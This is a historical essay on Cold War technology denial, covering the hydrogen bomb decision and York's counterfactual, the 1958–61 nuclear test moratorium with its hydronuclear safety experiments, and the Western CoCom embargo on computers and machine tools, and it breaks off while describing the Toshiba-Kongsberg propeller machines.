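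In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. York had been the first director of Livermore, a weapons laboratory founded in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, and later worked for a ban on nuclear tests.

In November 1952 the United States tested two very large bombs in the Pacific. Mike, the first true superbomb, used a small fission explosion to set off a large fusion one and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). King used fission alone and yielded half a megaton. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, had suggested King as a substitute for the superbomb. On 12 August 1953 the Soviets exploded a device the Americans called Joe 4, which contained some fusion fuel but probably yielded less than King. On 1 March 1954 the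 Americans tested Bravo, a 15-megaton design that a plane could readily carry. The Soviets exploded their first true superbomb on 22 November 1955, three years after Mike and twenty months after Bravo.

York then assumed that the United States had renounced the Super in January 1950, that the Soviets had ignored its example, and that the Americans had pursued the booster and better fission bombs, as the committee wished. King would still have gone off by November 1952, so Joe 4 would have let the Soviets match, but not exceed, the damage the Americans could do with one bomb. But it would have alarmed Washington into a crash programme with wider support than the real one had. At the real programme's pace, the Americans would have tested Mike in April 1956. York thought they would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 they would have had test data from the booster, much better computers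 and three more years of theory.

The Soviet date was harder to estimate. In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviets kept to their actual schedule. In his "most probable" world, they took until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed.

| | Actual world | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash programme begins | Early 1950 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
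| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 9 months to just over 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

In York's worst plausible case, restraint would have erased the United States' three-year lead and perhaps left it a few months behind. He considered a few months harmless, because turning a first test into an arsenal took years and American factories could produce far more. In the most probable case, the United States would have kept a substantial lead and both countries would have got the bomb later. York also saw a chance, much less than even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to do without the weapon.

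### How well the estimate holds up

York's American dates assume that a programme begun in 1953 would have found a working design as quickly as the real one did. Bethe (1982), in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 when the subject was still classified, gives reasons for and against this assumption.

The programme Truman ordered was based on a design that could not work. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the 1946 calculations by Teller's group and found that the bomb would need an extraordinary amount of tritium. Further calculations by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the fuel would not keep burning even if a fission bomb could light it. Teller had no solution until early 1951, when he and Ulam worked out how to use the energy of a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before it burned. Bethe thought this discovery as surprising as that of fission,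 and warned that it would be "folly" to count on such miracles. In an earlier, secret history from 1952, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews, he attributed the discovery to a series of accidents.

Some of those accidents would not have happened without the crash programme. Los Alamos added a test called George to its 1951 series because of the Soviet bomb, and the scientists happened to choose a version in which radiation carried the energy from the fission bomb to the fuel. Teller's half of the invention built on that idea. But Ulam came to his half while studying fission weapons, work the advisers wanted to expand. York is probably right that the Americans would have found the design eventually, but his seven-month range for the first test looks much too narrow.

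York believed that a later start would have gone faster, and Bethe's account supports him. The hydrogen bomb needed efficient fission bombs and fast computers, and neither was ready before about 1951. Bethe also suggested a compromise that nobody had tried, in which Los Alamos would intensify theoretical work while the government put off any major construction. The United States would have lost almost nothing by doing this in 1950, when the theory was still wrong, and Ulam's calculations might have come before the president committed himself in public.

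Another weakness of York's method is its assumption that Joe 4 would have triggered the American crash programme. The Soviets might have gone straight to a superbomb, as the Americans did, and the crash programme would then have begun only in November 1955. At the real programme's pace, it would have produced an American superbomb in the summer of 1958, more than two and a half years after the Soviet one. York's "worst plausible" world is therefore milder than the worst one. Bethe had considered the more extreme case, in which the Soviets had the bomb and the Americans had none, and concluded in 1954 that the position "would not be untenable".

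York's most probable world depends on how much Mike helped the Soviets. Hirsch and Mathews explain how Mike's fallout could have revealed the design. Compressing the fuel packs the neutrons together, so heavy nuclei in the bomb absorb many of them in quick succession and turn into isotopes that do not exist in nature. A chemist who measures these isotopes in airborne dust can infer the compression. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris and later published their analysis in open journals. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Soviet scientists could "definitely" have learned from the fallout and would have needed about three years to use what they learned. He also said British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the idea from Soviet fallout the Americans had given them.

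The Soviets could have used the fallout, but Hirsch and Mathews admit that nobody knows whether they did. The three-year interval proves little, because a capable team could plausibly have taken that long to reach the design alone after Joe 4. Even without the fallout, the Soviets knew from Mike that a much larger bomb was possible, which may have encouraged them to look for a new design. If neither clue mattered, the Soviets would have kept to their actual schedule without Mike, and York's worst plausible world would be the likely one.

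It is also unclear how much of the three-year American lead came from denial. The secrets about the Super that Fuchs could have passed to Moscow described the failed design, and Bethe thought they would only have wasted Soviet effort. The valuable secret was the compression idea of early 1951, and the Mike test scattered evidence of it through the atmosphere some twenty months later. The Americans used most of their lead to build on Mike, exploding six more superbomb designs in the spring of 1954, including Bravo.

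Strauss held that the United States would have been at the Soviets' mercy if it had begun work only after a Soviet test. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and accepts York's technical argument, but not its politics. He thinks any president who renounced the bomb would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviets had then seemed to break through. Bundy therefore considers Truman's decision right on the evidence Truman had, but says the president should have had a better choice than building the bomb or giving it up alone, such as proposing that neither country explode a thermonuclear device. Each side could have continued its theoretical work and relied on detecting the other's tests. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, but nobody asked them to develop the idea.

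### Postponing the first test

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, took up the idea in 1952. He and Oppenheimer were on a panel of outside consultants advising the State Department on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) records that on 6 May Bush suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. The United States could then learn whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting Soviet territory. Bush offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. John Ferguson, of the department's planning staff, objected that it undermined the position, held by Washington since the Baruch Plan of 1946, that disarmament required inspection. Those present agreed that the idea deserved careful study.

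Bush wanted an agreement before Mike went off, since a ban could no longer keep the superbomb out of the world once one country had proven it. He also thought the fallout would help the Soviets. As head of the panel that reviewed the evidence on the first Soviet atomic bomb, he knew that its debris had revealed the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it. He took his case privately to Acheson, who thought the test had too much technical success and political support behind it to be stopped. Nobody asked Truman to delay it for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested, for unrelated reasons, waiting until after the presidential election, Truman objected that this would let politics affect national security. Mike went off on schedule, three days before the vote.

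Postponing the test in 1952 would have set the American program back much less than renouncing the bomb in 1950. Los Alamos had finished the theoretical design in June, so the Americans would have been delaying a nearly finished device. Mike weighed around 80 tons and was not a weapon, and officials expected to need another year and a half after a successful test to stockpile usable bombs. If the Soviets had accepted an American offer of a mutual pledge and then exploded Joe 4 in August 1953, the United States could have tested Mike within a few months and still been about two years ahead of the first Soviet superbomb, instead of three. Deliverable American bombs would have arrived about a year later than they did.

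The offer would have had to define carefully what it banned, because Joe 4 burned some fusion fuel without being a superbomb, and so did the American booster test of 1951. But American scientists could tell the difference. Bethe chaired the committee that analysed Joe 4's fallout and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb.

A workable definition would still not have answered Ferguson's objection. In the autumn of 1949 Oppenheimer had warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the official American one would provoke too much dissent to win approval before Truman decided. By 1952 officials had spent six years telling the world that no agreement was safe without inspectors, and a simple pledge would have weakened their case.

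### Why restraint lost

Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China within the previous two years, and the Soviets had blockaded Berlin. In that atmosphere, Truman wanted to know whether the Russians could build the bomb, and he was right to think they would try. York found that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, and Bundy found no sign that Stalin hesitated. The advisers claimed that a Soviet Super would not endanger the United States while it had so many atomic bombs. Truman never read the analysis that accompanied his committee's recommendation.

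Secrecy made that claim hard to judge. Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, though he was advising Acheson on whether the country needed a stronger bomb. The General Advisory Committee had wanted enough information declassified that the president could explain a refusal to the public, but its members kept their own report secret and did not lobby for it. Rabi later regretted leaving the lobbying to the other side. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief arguing for the Super and hinted that Congress might react badly if he refused. The press was beginning to report the debate, and Truman wanted to decide before it spread.

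The armed services and laboratories had interests of their own. Oppenheimer's support for battlefield nuclear weapons and air defence angered the air force, which saw both as rivals to its bombers for money and plutonium. Teller left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951 after disputes over staff and the date of the Mike test, and campaigned for a second laboratory. Bethe complained that senior scientists lost time answering that campaign in Washington while they were preparing Mike. The Commission founded Livermore in July 1952, too late to contribute to Mike, and the two laboratories then competed to design thermonuclear weapons.

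In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. One charge against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, set that charge aside, but held that anyone advising on such matters must be convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy observes that this test would have ruled out President Eisenhower.

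## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

From November 1958 to August 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Each government stopped on condition that the others did, so the pause did not result from technology denial. It contrasts usefully with the years of the American monopoly and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, because American weapon designers spent part of the pause finding out whether bombs already in service could explode by accident.

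### How three governments came to stop

The three countries set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The explosions spread radioactive dust around the world, and public fear of it grew after the Bravo test of 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower disliked what testing did to his country's reputation. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his officials disagreed about whether to stop testing, and he did nothing until the Soviet government announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing on its own.

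That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether each could detect the other's tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the others did the same. All three governments hurried to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 13 tests in seven days at the end of October, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in November.

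Britain's further condition was access to American test results. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan would not give up testing without them, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off from American weapon data. Congress amended the Act in July 1958. According to State Department records, Macmillan was still seeking assurances about the data on 20 August, two days before Eisenhower's announcement. The United States therefore obtained the pause partly by giving up some of its secrecy.

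### Whether a ban would preserve the American lead

Some of Eisenhower's advisers favoured a halt because they thought the United States was ahead. If neither side can test, the side that is behind loses its best way of catching up. The White House science office made this argument in a paper that Keeny forwarded on 15 August 1958 (*Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*). The office wrote that after Hardtack, that year's American test series, the United States would probably have better warheads than the Soviet Union in every category. More tests would improve American weapons but would not increase the lead, and might shrink it, because Soviet designers were advancing quickly. The office added that an earlier halt would have preserved a much larger lead.

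In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles)*, written in March 1958, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles agreed that the gap would close more slowly without tests. But he expected it to close anyway, through espionage, clever substitutes for testing and perhaps secret tests. He also denied that warhead design was a good measure of military strength. If a ban kept Soviet designers from making a light, powerful warhead, Soviet engineers could build a missile that carried a heavier one. Like the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he believed that a halt would be a "distinct disadvantage" unless it came with wider disarmament. He expected a halt to cut short the development of safer weapons, among other programmes.

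Hans Bethe chaired a working group with members from both camps. The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* records the group's estimate that by the end of 1958 the United States would lead in nearly all weight classes of warhead. The group also expected the Soviets to have warheads that met most of their major military needs, and its members could not agree on whether a halt to testing would help or harm the United States.

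Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more worried about allies. At a meeting in April, he warned that unless the United States soon showed it favoured reducing arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years (Dulles, 1958, *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower*). He asked whether refining nuclear weapons was worth the country's "moral isolation". The lead in warheads made a halt easier to defend, but the pressure to stop testing came from concern about fallout and from diplomacy.

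### One-point safety

A fission bomb called the primary sets off a hydrogen bomb. In a typical primary, ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium and squeezes it until a chain reaction starts. Most early weapons kept part of the core away from the explosive until the weapon was about to be used, so a plane crash could set off the explosive without causing a nuclear explosion.

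Boosted primaries, which the United States first tested in 1955, were smaller and lighter, and their designers often had no practical way to keep the parts separate, so they had to make the fully assembled weapon safe. In normal use the explosive detonates all around the core at once, but in an accident it would probably detonate at a single point and squeeze the core unevenly. A warhead is one-point safe if such an accident cannot produce a nuclear yield. The later American standard requires the chance of a yield above four pounds of TNT to be less than one in a million (Cochran and Paine, *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, 1995).

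Designers in the 1950s could not reliably calculate whether a weapon was one-point safe, so they set off the explosive in a real weapon at one point and measured the yield. A safe design yielded almost nothing, while an unsafe one could yield the equivalent of tons of TNT. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, the main account of this work, was written by two Los Alamos scientists (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987). It reports that more than a third of the laboratory's 29 tests of boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests. The hurried American series of autumn 1958 almost entirely tested one-point safety. Only some designs appeared to pass, and factories went on producing some of those.

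With testing suspended, the designers had time to review the puzzling results. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer reported that a weapon's safety seemed to depend on exactly where the explosion started, so a design that had passed when the scientists set it off at one point might fail at another. This cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons.

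### The hydronuclear experiments

Los Alamos could add mechanical safety devices or redesign the weapons. Thorn and Westervelt say mechanical devices were very undesirable and in some important cases impossible, and a redesign seemed to need tests that the pause had ruled out. To get around this, the laboratory proposed in August 1959 to build a primary with so little plutonium or uranium that no chain reaction could start, and set off its explosive at one point. The scientists would then repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time, until they detected neutrons beginning to multiply. From this they could work out how the complete weapon would behave in an accident. They called the experiments "hydronuclear".

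The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure that his staff were not cheating on the moratorium, and he told Washington they had to know that the president understood the full implications of the work. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, assured Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved the plan without announcing it, and officials ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

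Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments at a remote site on its own land. The table shows those that Thorn and Westervelt describe in most detail.

| Date | Subject | Largest release of nuclear energy, in pounds of high explosive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January to 11 February 1960 | A deployed weapon (nine experiments) | About 0.001 |
| Ending 15 March 1960 | The same question, with the explosion starting at a different point | About 0.001 |
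| By 1 April 1960 | A second deployed weapon | About 0.001 |
| After April 1960 | How plutonium and uranium behave under pressure | About 0.001 |
| Later | A weapon about to enter production | About 0.01 |
| June 1961 | A modified weapon without boosting | 0.4 |

By April 1960, ten months after Osborne and Sayer's warning, the scientists had answered the most urgent questions. The first weapon needed changing, but by luck Los Alamos had tested a safer version at full power before the pause, so the military could convert the existing weapons to it. The weapon about to enter production also needed changing. The scientists could specify a safe version but had no idea how powerful it would be, so the weapon had to wait until after testing resumed. It then took a long series of tests to produce a design that was both safe and powerful enough.

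In January 1966 an American B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the high explosive in at least one of its hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the changes made after the experiments had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear blast more than a thousandfold. They do not give the risk itself, so we cannot tell from their estimate how close Spain came to a disaster.

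Cochran and Paine, who wanted a complete ban on tests, argue that the June 1961 experiment probably checked the power, rather than the safety, of a new battlefield warhead, the W-54, which had entered production that April. The weapon's identity was still secret, so they infer this from the timing and the description. Even if they are right, designers used the other experiments to find and fix a real danger that they might have missed for longer if they had been busy preparing the next test series.

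### Locks on warheads

Anyone who knows how to fire a one-point-safe warhead can still set it off. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, where American guards were supposed to keep control of them until the president ordered their use. In December 1960 members of Congress toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They saw American bombs already loaded on allied planes, guarded by a single American sentry.

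Agnew pressed for a lock that engineers were developing at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. This became the permissive action link, which keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters a code held by senior commanders. Some officers objected that the locks might fail or that the codes might arrive too late in a war. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe. The Navy did not put them on its submarine missiles for decades.

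The United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it could add the locks without giving up any of that lead, because engineers could develop them without a nuclear test and fitting them did not delay new weapons. The locks also let the United States leave its weapons with allies while denying them independent use. By contrast, it shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, discussed them in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar.

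### How the pause ended

During the moratorium, negotiators in Geneva tried to turn it into a treaty. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor, and the Soviets wanted a veto over the visits. By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which would be halted temporarily. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of an agreement at the Paris summit that month disappeared.

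The pause had already weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing again. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. By the summer of 1961 the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were pressing Kennedy to resume. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* records that American experts did not know whether the Soviets had tested in secret. According to the State Department's document list *August 1961*, Kennedy on 7 August approved raising the limit on laboratory experiments to one ton, 2,000 times the limit McCone had promised. The next day the White House asked for a standby plan to resume full tests.

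The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, it began a series of about 50 tests, the largest of nearly 60 megatons. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail". American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets also had technical reasons, and the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) gives missile defence as probably the most urgent.

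Bethe led the panel that judged which side had gained. Time's *the atom decision to test* reported early in 1962 that the panel found the Soviets were catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. For warheads of about 1,000 pounds or more, Soviet designs now produced as much explosive power for their weight as the best designs the Americans could project from their 1958 tests.

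These gains came from testing, which supports the science office's argument that a ban protected the American lead. But the Soviets chose when the ban ended and had a long series of tests ready. The Americans resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. Thorn and Westervelt say that much of the Los Alamos testing staff had moved to other work within the first year, and that the hydronuclear programme restored some of the skill needed to resume. Quarles had warned in 1958 that during a halt, any advantage from new discoveries would go to the side that kept up its effort and was readier to break an agreement.

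### What later officials took from it

Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In August 1963, the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs accepted it only on condition that Kennedy continue testing and improve monitoring. Burr and Montford conclude that by making underground tests routine, the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

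Thorn and Westervelt concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" during a halt in testing. They worked for a laboratory with an interest in testing, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a test ban also stops some of the work that makes weapons safe. The laboratory could fix the first weapon only because it happened to have tested a replacement. When President Carter's officials negotiated a complete test ban in the late 1970s, they decided it should allow hydronuclear experiments of up to 100 pounds.

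Cochran and Paine opposed such exceptions in 1995. They argued that the United States had by then tested enough one-point-safe primaries that if a warhead proved dangerous, the military could replace it, add a mechanical safety device or change how crews handled it. Los Alamos had few of those choices in 1959. The military had put its newest designs into service before anyone understood how they could fail.

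## The embargo on computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc, 1949–1991

The Western embargo on computers, machine tools and other advanced industrial goods lasted more than forty years, compared with four for the American atomic monopoly. When it ended, Soviet computers were still years behind American ones. The embargo is the hardest Cold War technology denial to judge, even though it looks like the most successful, because Soviet industry had many internal reasons for lagging.

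### How CoCom worked

CoCom grew out of private talks between the United States, Britain and France, and began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had fifteen, including West Germany and Japan. Its founders probably never signed anything, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress. Members followed the licensing rules they had all agreed on, but no law or treaty obliged them to. European officials wanted CoCom to stay informal, and West Germans told the study's researchers that it would probably collapse if governments had to defend it in their parliaments.

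CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, for nuclear materials and reactors, and for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and precision instruments. Nearly all the arguments concerned the industrial list, which had three grades. Members could sell the most sensitive items to a communist country only with CoCom's permission. They could sell a second group up to a set quantity, and they could sell the rest if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958. From the mid-1960s it stayed at around 150.

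Delegates met in Paris every week to consider requests for exceptions. They had to agree unanimously, so one objection could stop a sale, but they rarely objected. Of the 1,087 requests before them in 1977, they approved 836 and rejected 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. It also submitted the most requests, because its companies led the world in computers, which made up more than half the value of approved sales in every year from 1974 to 1977.

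In the early years Washington could use aid to press its allies. It gave western Europe about $6.3 billion in 1949, when those countries' trade with eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. American law allowed the government to cut off aid to an ally that sold embargoed goods, but no president did. A member could also declare that its national interest required a sale. Governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years, partly because they could settle awkward cases privately or never submit them.

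The allies agreed to keep weapons from the Soviet Union but disagreed about most other export controls. American businessmen complained that France had sold Poland semiconductor technology that no American company could have exported. Europeans suspected the Americans of using CoCom to hold back competitors. Galeev and Sastry note that only the United States tried to control what happened to its goods after a foreign buyer resold them. Most allied governments refused to help enforce those rules on their own companies.

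American officials also spread their effort thinly. The 1987 National Academies panel estimated that up to half of the country's non-military manufactured exports in 1985 needed some kind of licence, and found that 90 percent of licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries. A customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs". CoCom did not lift its controls on most personal computers until 1990, when anyone could buy one made in Taiwan or South Korea.

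### How far behind the Soviets were

Soviet computing started out close to the West's. In the late 1950s its ideas and machines seriously challenged Western work, according to *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on the embargo (Cappiello 2010). By 1967 foreign computers were far superior to Soviet ones. Western estimates of the gap become more frequent after that, but they do not all measure the same thing.

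In 1977 Time reported that Western experts thought Soviet computers were three to ten years behind, depending on the type. A 1983 intelligence estimate, since declassified by the CIA, compared the technology each side could put into future weapons. The most careful estimate is the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports another CIA figure, from 1986. The National Academies panels of 1987 and 1991 reviewed the intelligence, some of it secret, and the later panel published its findings in *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* (1991).

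| Date | Who estimated | What they compared | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Western experts, in Time | Computers | 3 to 10 years, not closing |
| 1983 | US intelligence agencies | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, closing; up to 15 in parts of computing |
| March 1985 | CIA | First deliveries of civilian computer products | 3 to more than 10 years, growing |
| 1986 | CIA, reported by Merton | Semiconductor industries | 8 to 9 years |
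| 1987 | National Academies | Technology with civilian and military uses | 5 to 10 years, not closing |
| 1991 | National Academies | Key technologies | At least 5 to 10 years |

These estimates are not independent, because the panels relied heavily on the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The agencies judged in 1983 that the Soviets were catching up, but the CIA judged in 1985 that they were falling further behind. The two judgments differ partly because the 1983 estimate covered fields such as chemical weapons and directed energy, where the Soviets were strong.

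The 1985 analysts found that Soviet memory chips had the smallest lag, three to five years. Microprocessors and small computers were four to six years behind, mainframes seven to eight, and the best magnetic disks about ten. The United States had delivered its first commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976, and the analysts expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985.

Comparing dates of first delivery understates the Soviet lag because it ignores how many machines each side made. The American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 minicomputers by the end of 1981, while Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 a year in their main series by 1982. Western and Japanese companies shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The analysts thought that accounting for quantity and quality would add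 about four years to the mainframe lag.

A steady lag in years also hid a widening absolute gap in computing power. If chips double in capacity every two years, a country seven years behind has chips with about one eleventh of the leader's capacity. If both countries' capacity then grows a hundredfold, the ratio stays the same, but the absolute gap also grows a hundredfold.

### Why Soviet industry was late

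The CIA analysts listed the causes of the lag, and export controls were not among them. Planners could not respond quickly to design changes, so essential parts ran short. Managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from taking risks with new products. Secrecy kept one institute from learning what another had already done. Designers and factories worked so separately that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the plant that would make it. Officials also worried that computers might help opponents of the regime and loosen the state's control of information.

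Even when the West allowed a sale, the Soviet Union could struggle to use the technology, as a factory in Yerevan shows. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which keeps its contents without power and withstands radiation. The Americans had developed such memory for the guidance computers of their submarine missiles. The Japanese company delivered the plant in December 1976, with enough documentation to build copies of it, and stopped making the product itself that same year. The plant could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its designed output. The shortfall was attributed to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

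Soviet offices had similar trouble with simpler machines. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 percent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper, years after Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers.

In 1967 the Soviet Central Committee and Council of Ministers decided to import foreign computers as part of a plan to expand production, and moved resources from domestic designs to copying Western ones. The main result was Ryad, a family of mainframes that the Soviet Union and its allies modelled on IBM's System/360 and then on System/370. Copying appealed to planners because the machines could run software that IBM had already written. But the copies of both generations arrived seven to eight years after the originals, so a decade of work barely reduced the Soviet lag.

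Cappiello regards the decision as the point at which the Soviet Union gave up its independence in computing. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister, who said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". The decision came within months of the United States deciding to let eastern Europe license production lines for low-performance computers. In her view, the West did most damage by relaxing its controls, because the offer of foreign technology made Soviet research look like a waste of money. The timing is consistent with this view but does not prove that the offer was decisive. Soviet planners were already trying to cut research costs, and Cappiello accepts that domestic designers were unlikely to catch up with the West in any case.

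### How much the embargo added

Merton, an American diplomat, thinks the best indirect evidence that the embargo worked is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against it. The Soviets also built a large organisation to get around it. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, from the National Academies' 1987 panel, describes a fund of about half a billion roubles for buying Western documents and equipment, and tens of thousands of people working on the task. Richard Mueller, a West German smuggler, at one point had more than 75 companies he could use to buy controlled goods.

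This evidence shows that the Soviets wanted the goods and paid extra for them, but not how much sooner they would have had good computers with free access, since a buyer will lobby against anything that doubles the price. The smugglers also often succeeded. According to papers from a KGB officer whom the French code-named Farewell, Soviet agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of those they received. Around 70 percent of the items were under export control. The share was much the same in the next five years, although Western governments had tightened the rules. The panel warned that officials may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

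A 1985 study for the Pentagon tried to put a dollar value on the controls. Its experts picked 79 important cases from about 2,000 applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc, most of which the government had refused. They estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that NATO countries would have had to spend a similar amount in response. But they assumed that refused buyers got nothing elsewhere and that approved buyers could have used everything they bought. The panel asked the Pentagon for the data behind the figures and did not receive them.

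There is an estimate of the delay for one product, wide steel pipe. In November 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop selling it to the Soviet Union, which needed it for an oil pipeline to eastern Europe. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and pushed the Soviets to expand their own pipe-making.

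Computers were harder to replace than pipe. CIA analysts thought a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how a Western microprocessor was made, and Soviet copies of American designs appeared three to seven years after the originals. A licence with full instruction could have saved much of the time spent on that work. Access to Western production machines might have saved more, because the Soviets often had to split a processor across several chips when they could not reliably make it on one. But the Yerevan case suggests that Soviet factories would have wasted part of any such gain. An embargo delay of one to three years in ordinary computers, out of a total lag of roughly four to eight, would fit this evidence, but that is a guess and nobody has measured it.

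The embargo probably mattered more for the largest machines. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data, an American company, sell the Soviet Union a $13 million computer called the Cyber 76. The Soviets had been trying for three years to buy it for a weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. Control Data promised that its own technicians would look after the machine and that it would raise an alarm if anyone tried to use it for another purpose, but this did not reassure Defense Department scientists. The American government was already using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and track Soviet submarines.

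Smugglers could not easily hide the purchase of a supercomputer, and a country could not replace one by buying many small computers. The 1987 panel thought that a complete embargo was possible only for very expensive items that existed in small numbers, such as supercomputers. The CIA analysts were reasonably confident that a shortage of fast computers had cancelled, delayed or weakened some Soviet military systems, most likely in missile defence, but they could not identify a specific programme or the length of any delay. By 1988, a National Research Council panel considered many of the other computer controls virtually unenforceable and wanted governments to concentrate on supercomputers and the most advanced manufacturing processes (AP, 1988).

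Neither National Academies panel could connect the embargo to the strength of the Soviet armed forces. The 1991 panel reported that intelligence agencies still found it difficult to tell what Western technology had contributed to Soviet weapons, and that nothing as informative as the Farewell papers had appeared since. It also criticised analysts for judging Soviet needs by what Western forces would want, much as Groves had judged the Soviet bomb project by his own. The panels found that the general Soviet lag had not shrunk. By the Pentagon's count, the United States led in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and 15 of 20 in 1990. The Soviet Union led in none in 1986 and in two, conventional warheads and armour, in 1990.

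### The propeller machines

In late 1983 and early 1984 the Soviet Union received several large milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software. The machines could move in nine directions and cut complicated curved surfaces with the precision needed for quiet ship propellers. A badly shaped blade creates bubbles that collapse noisily, and sonar operators can hear them from far away.

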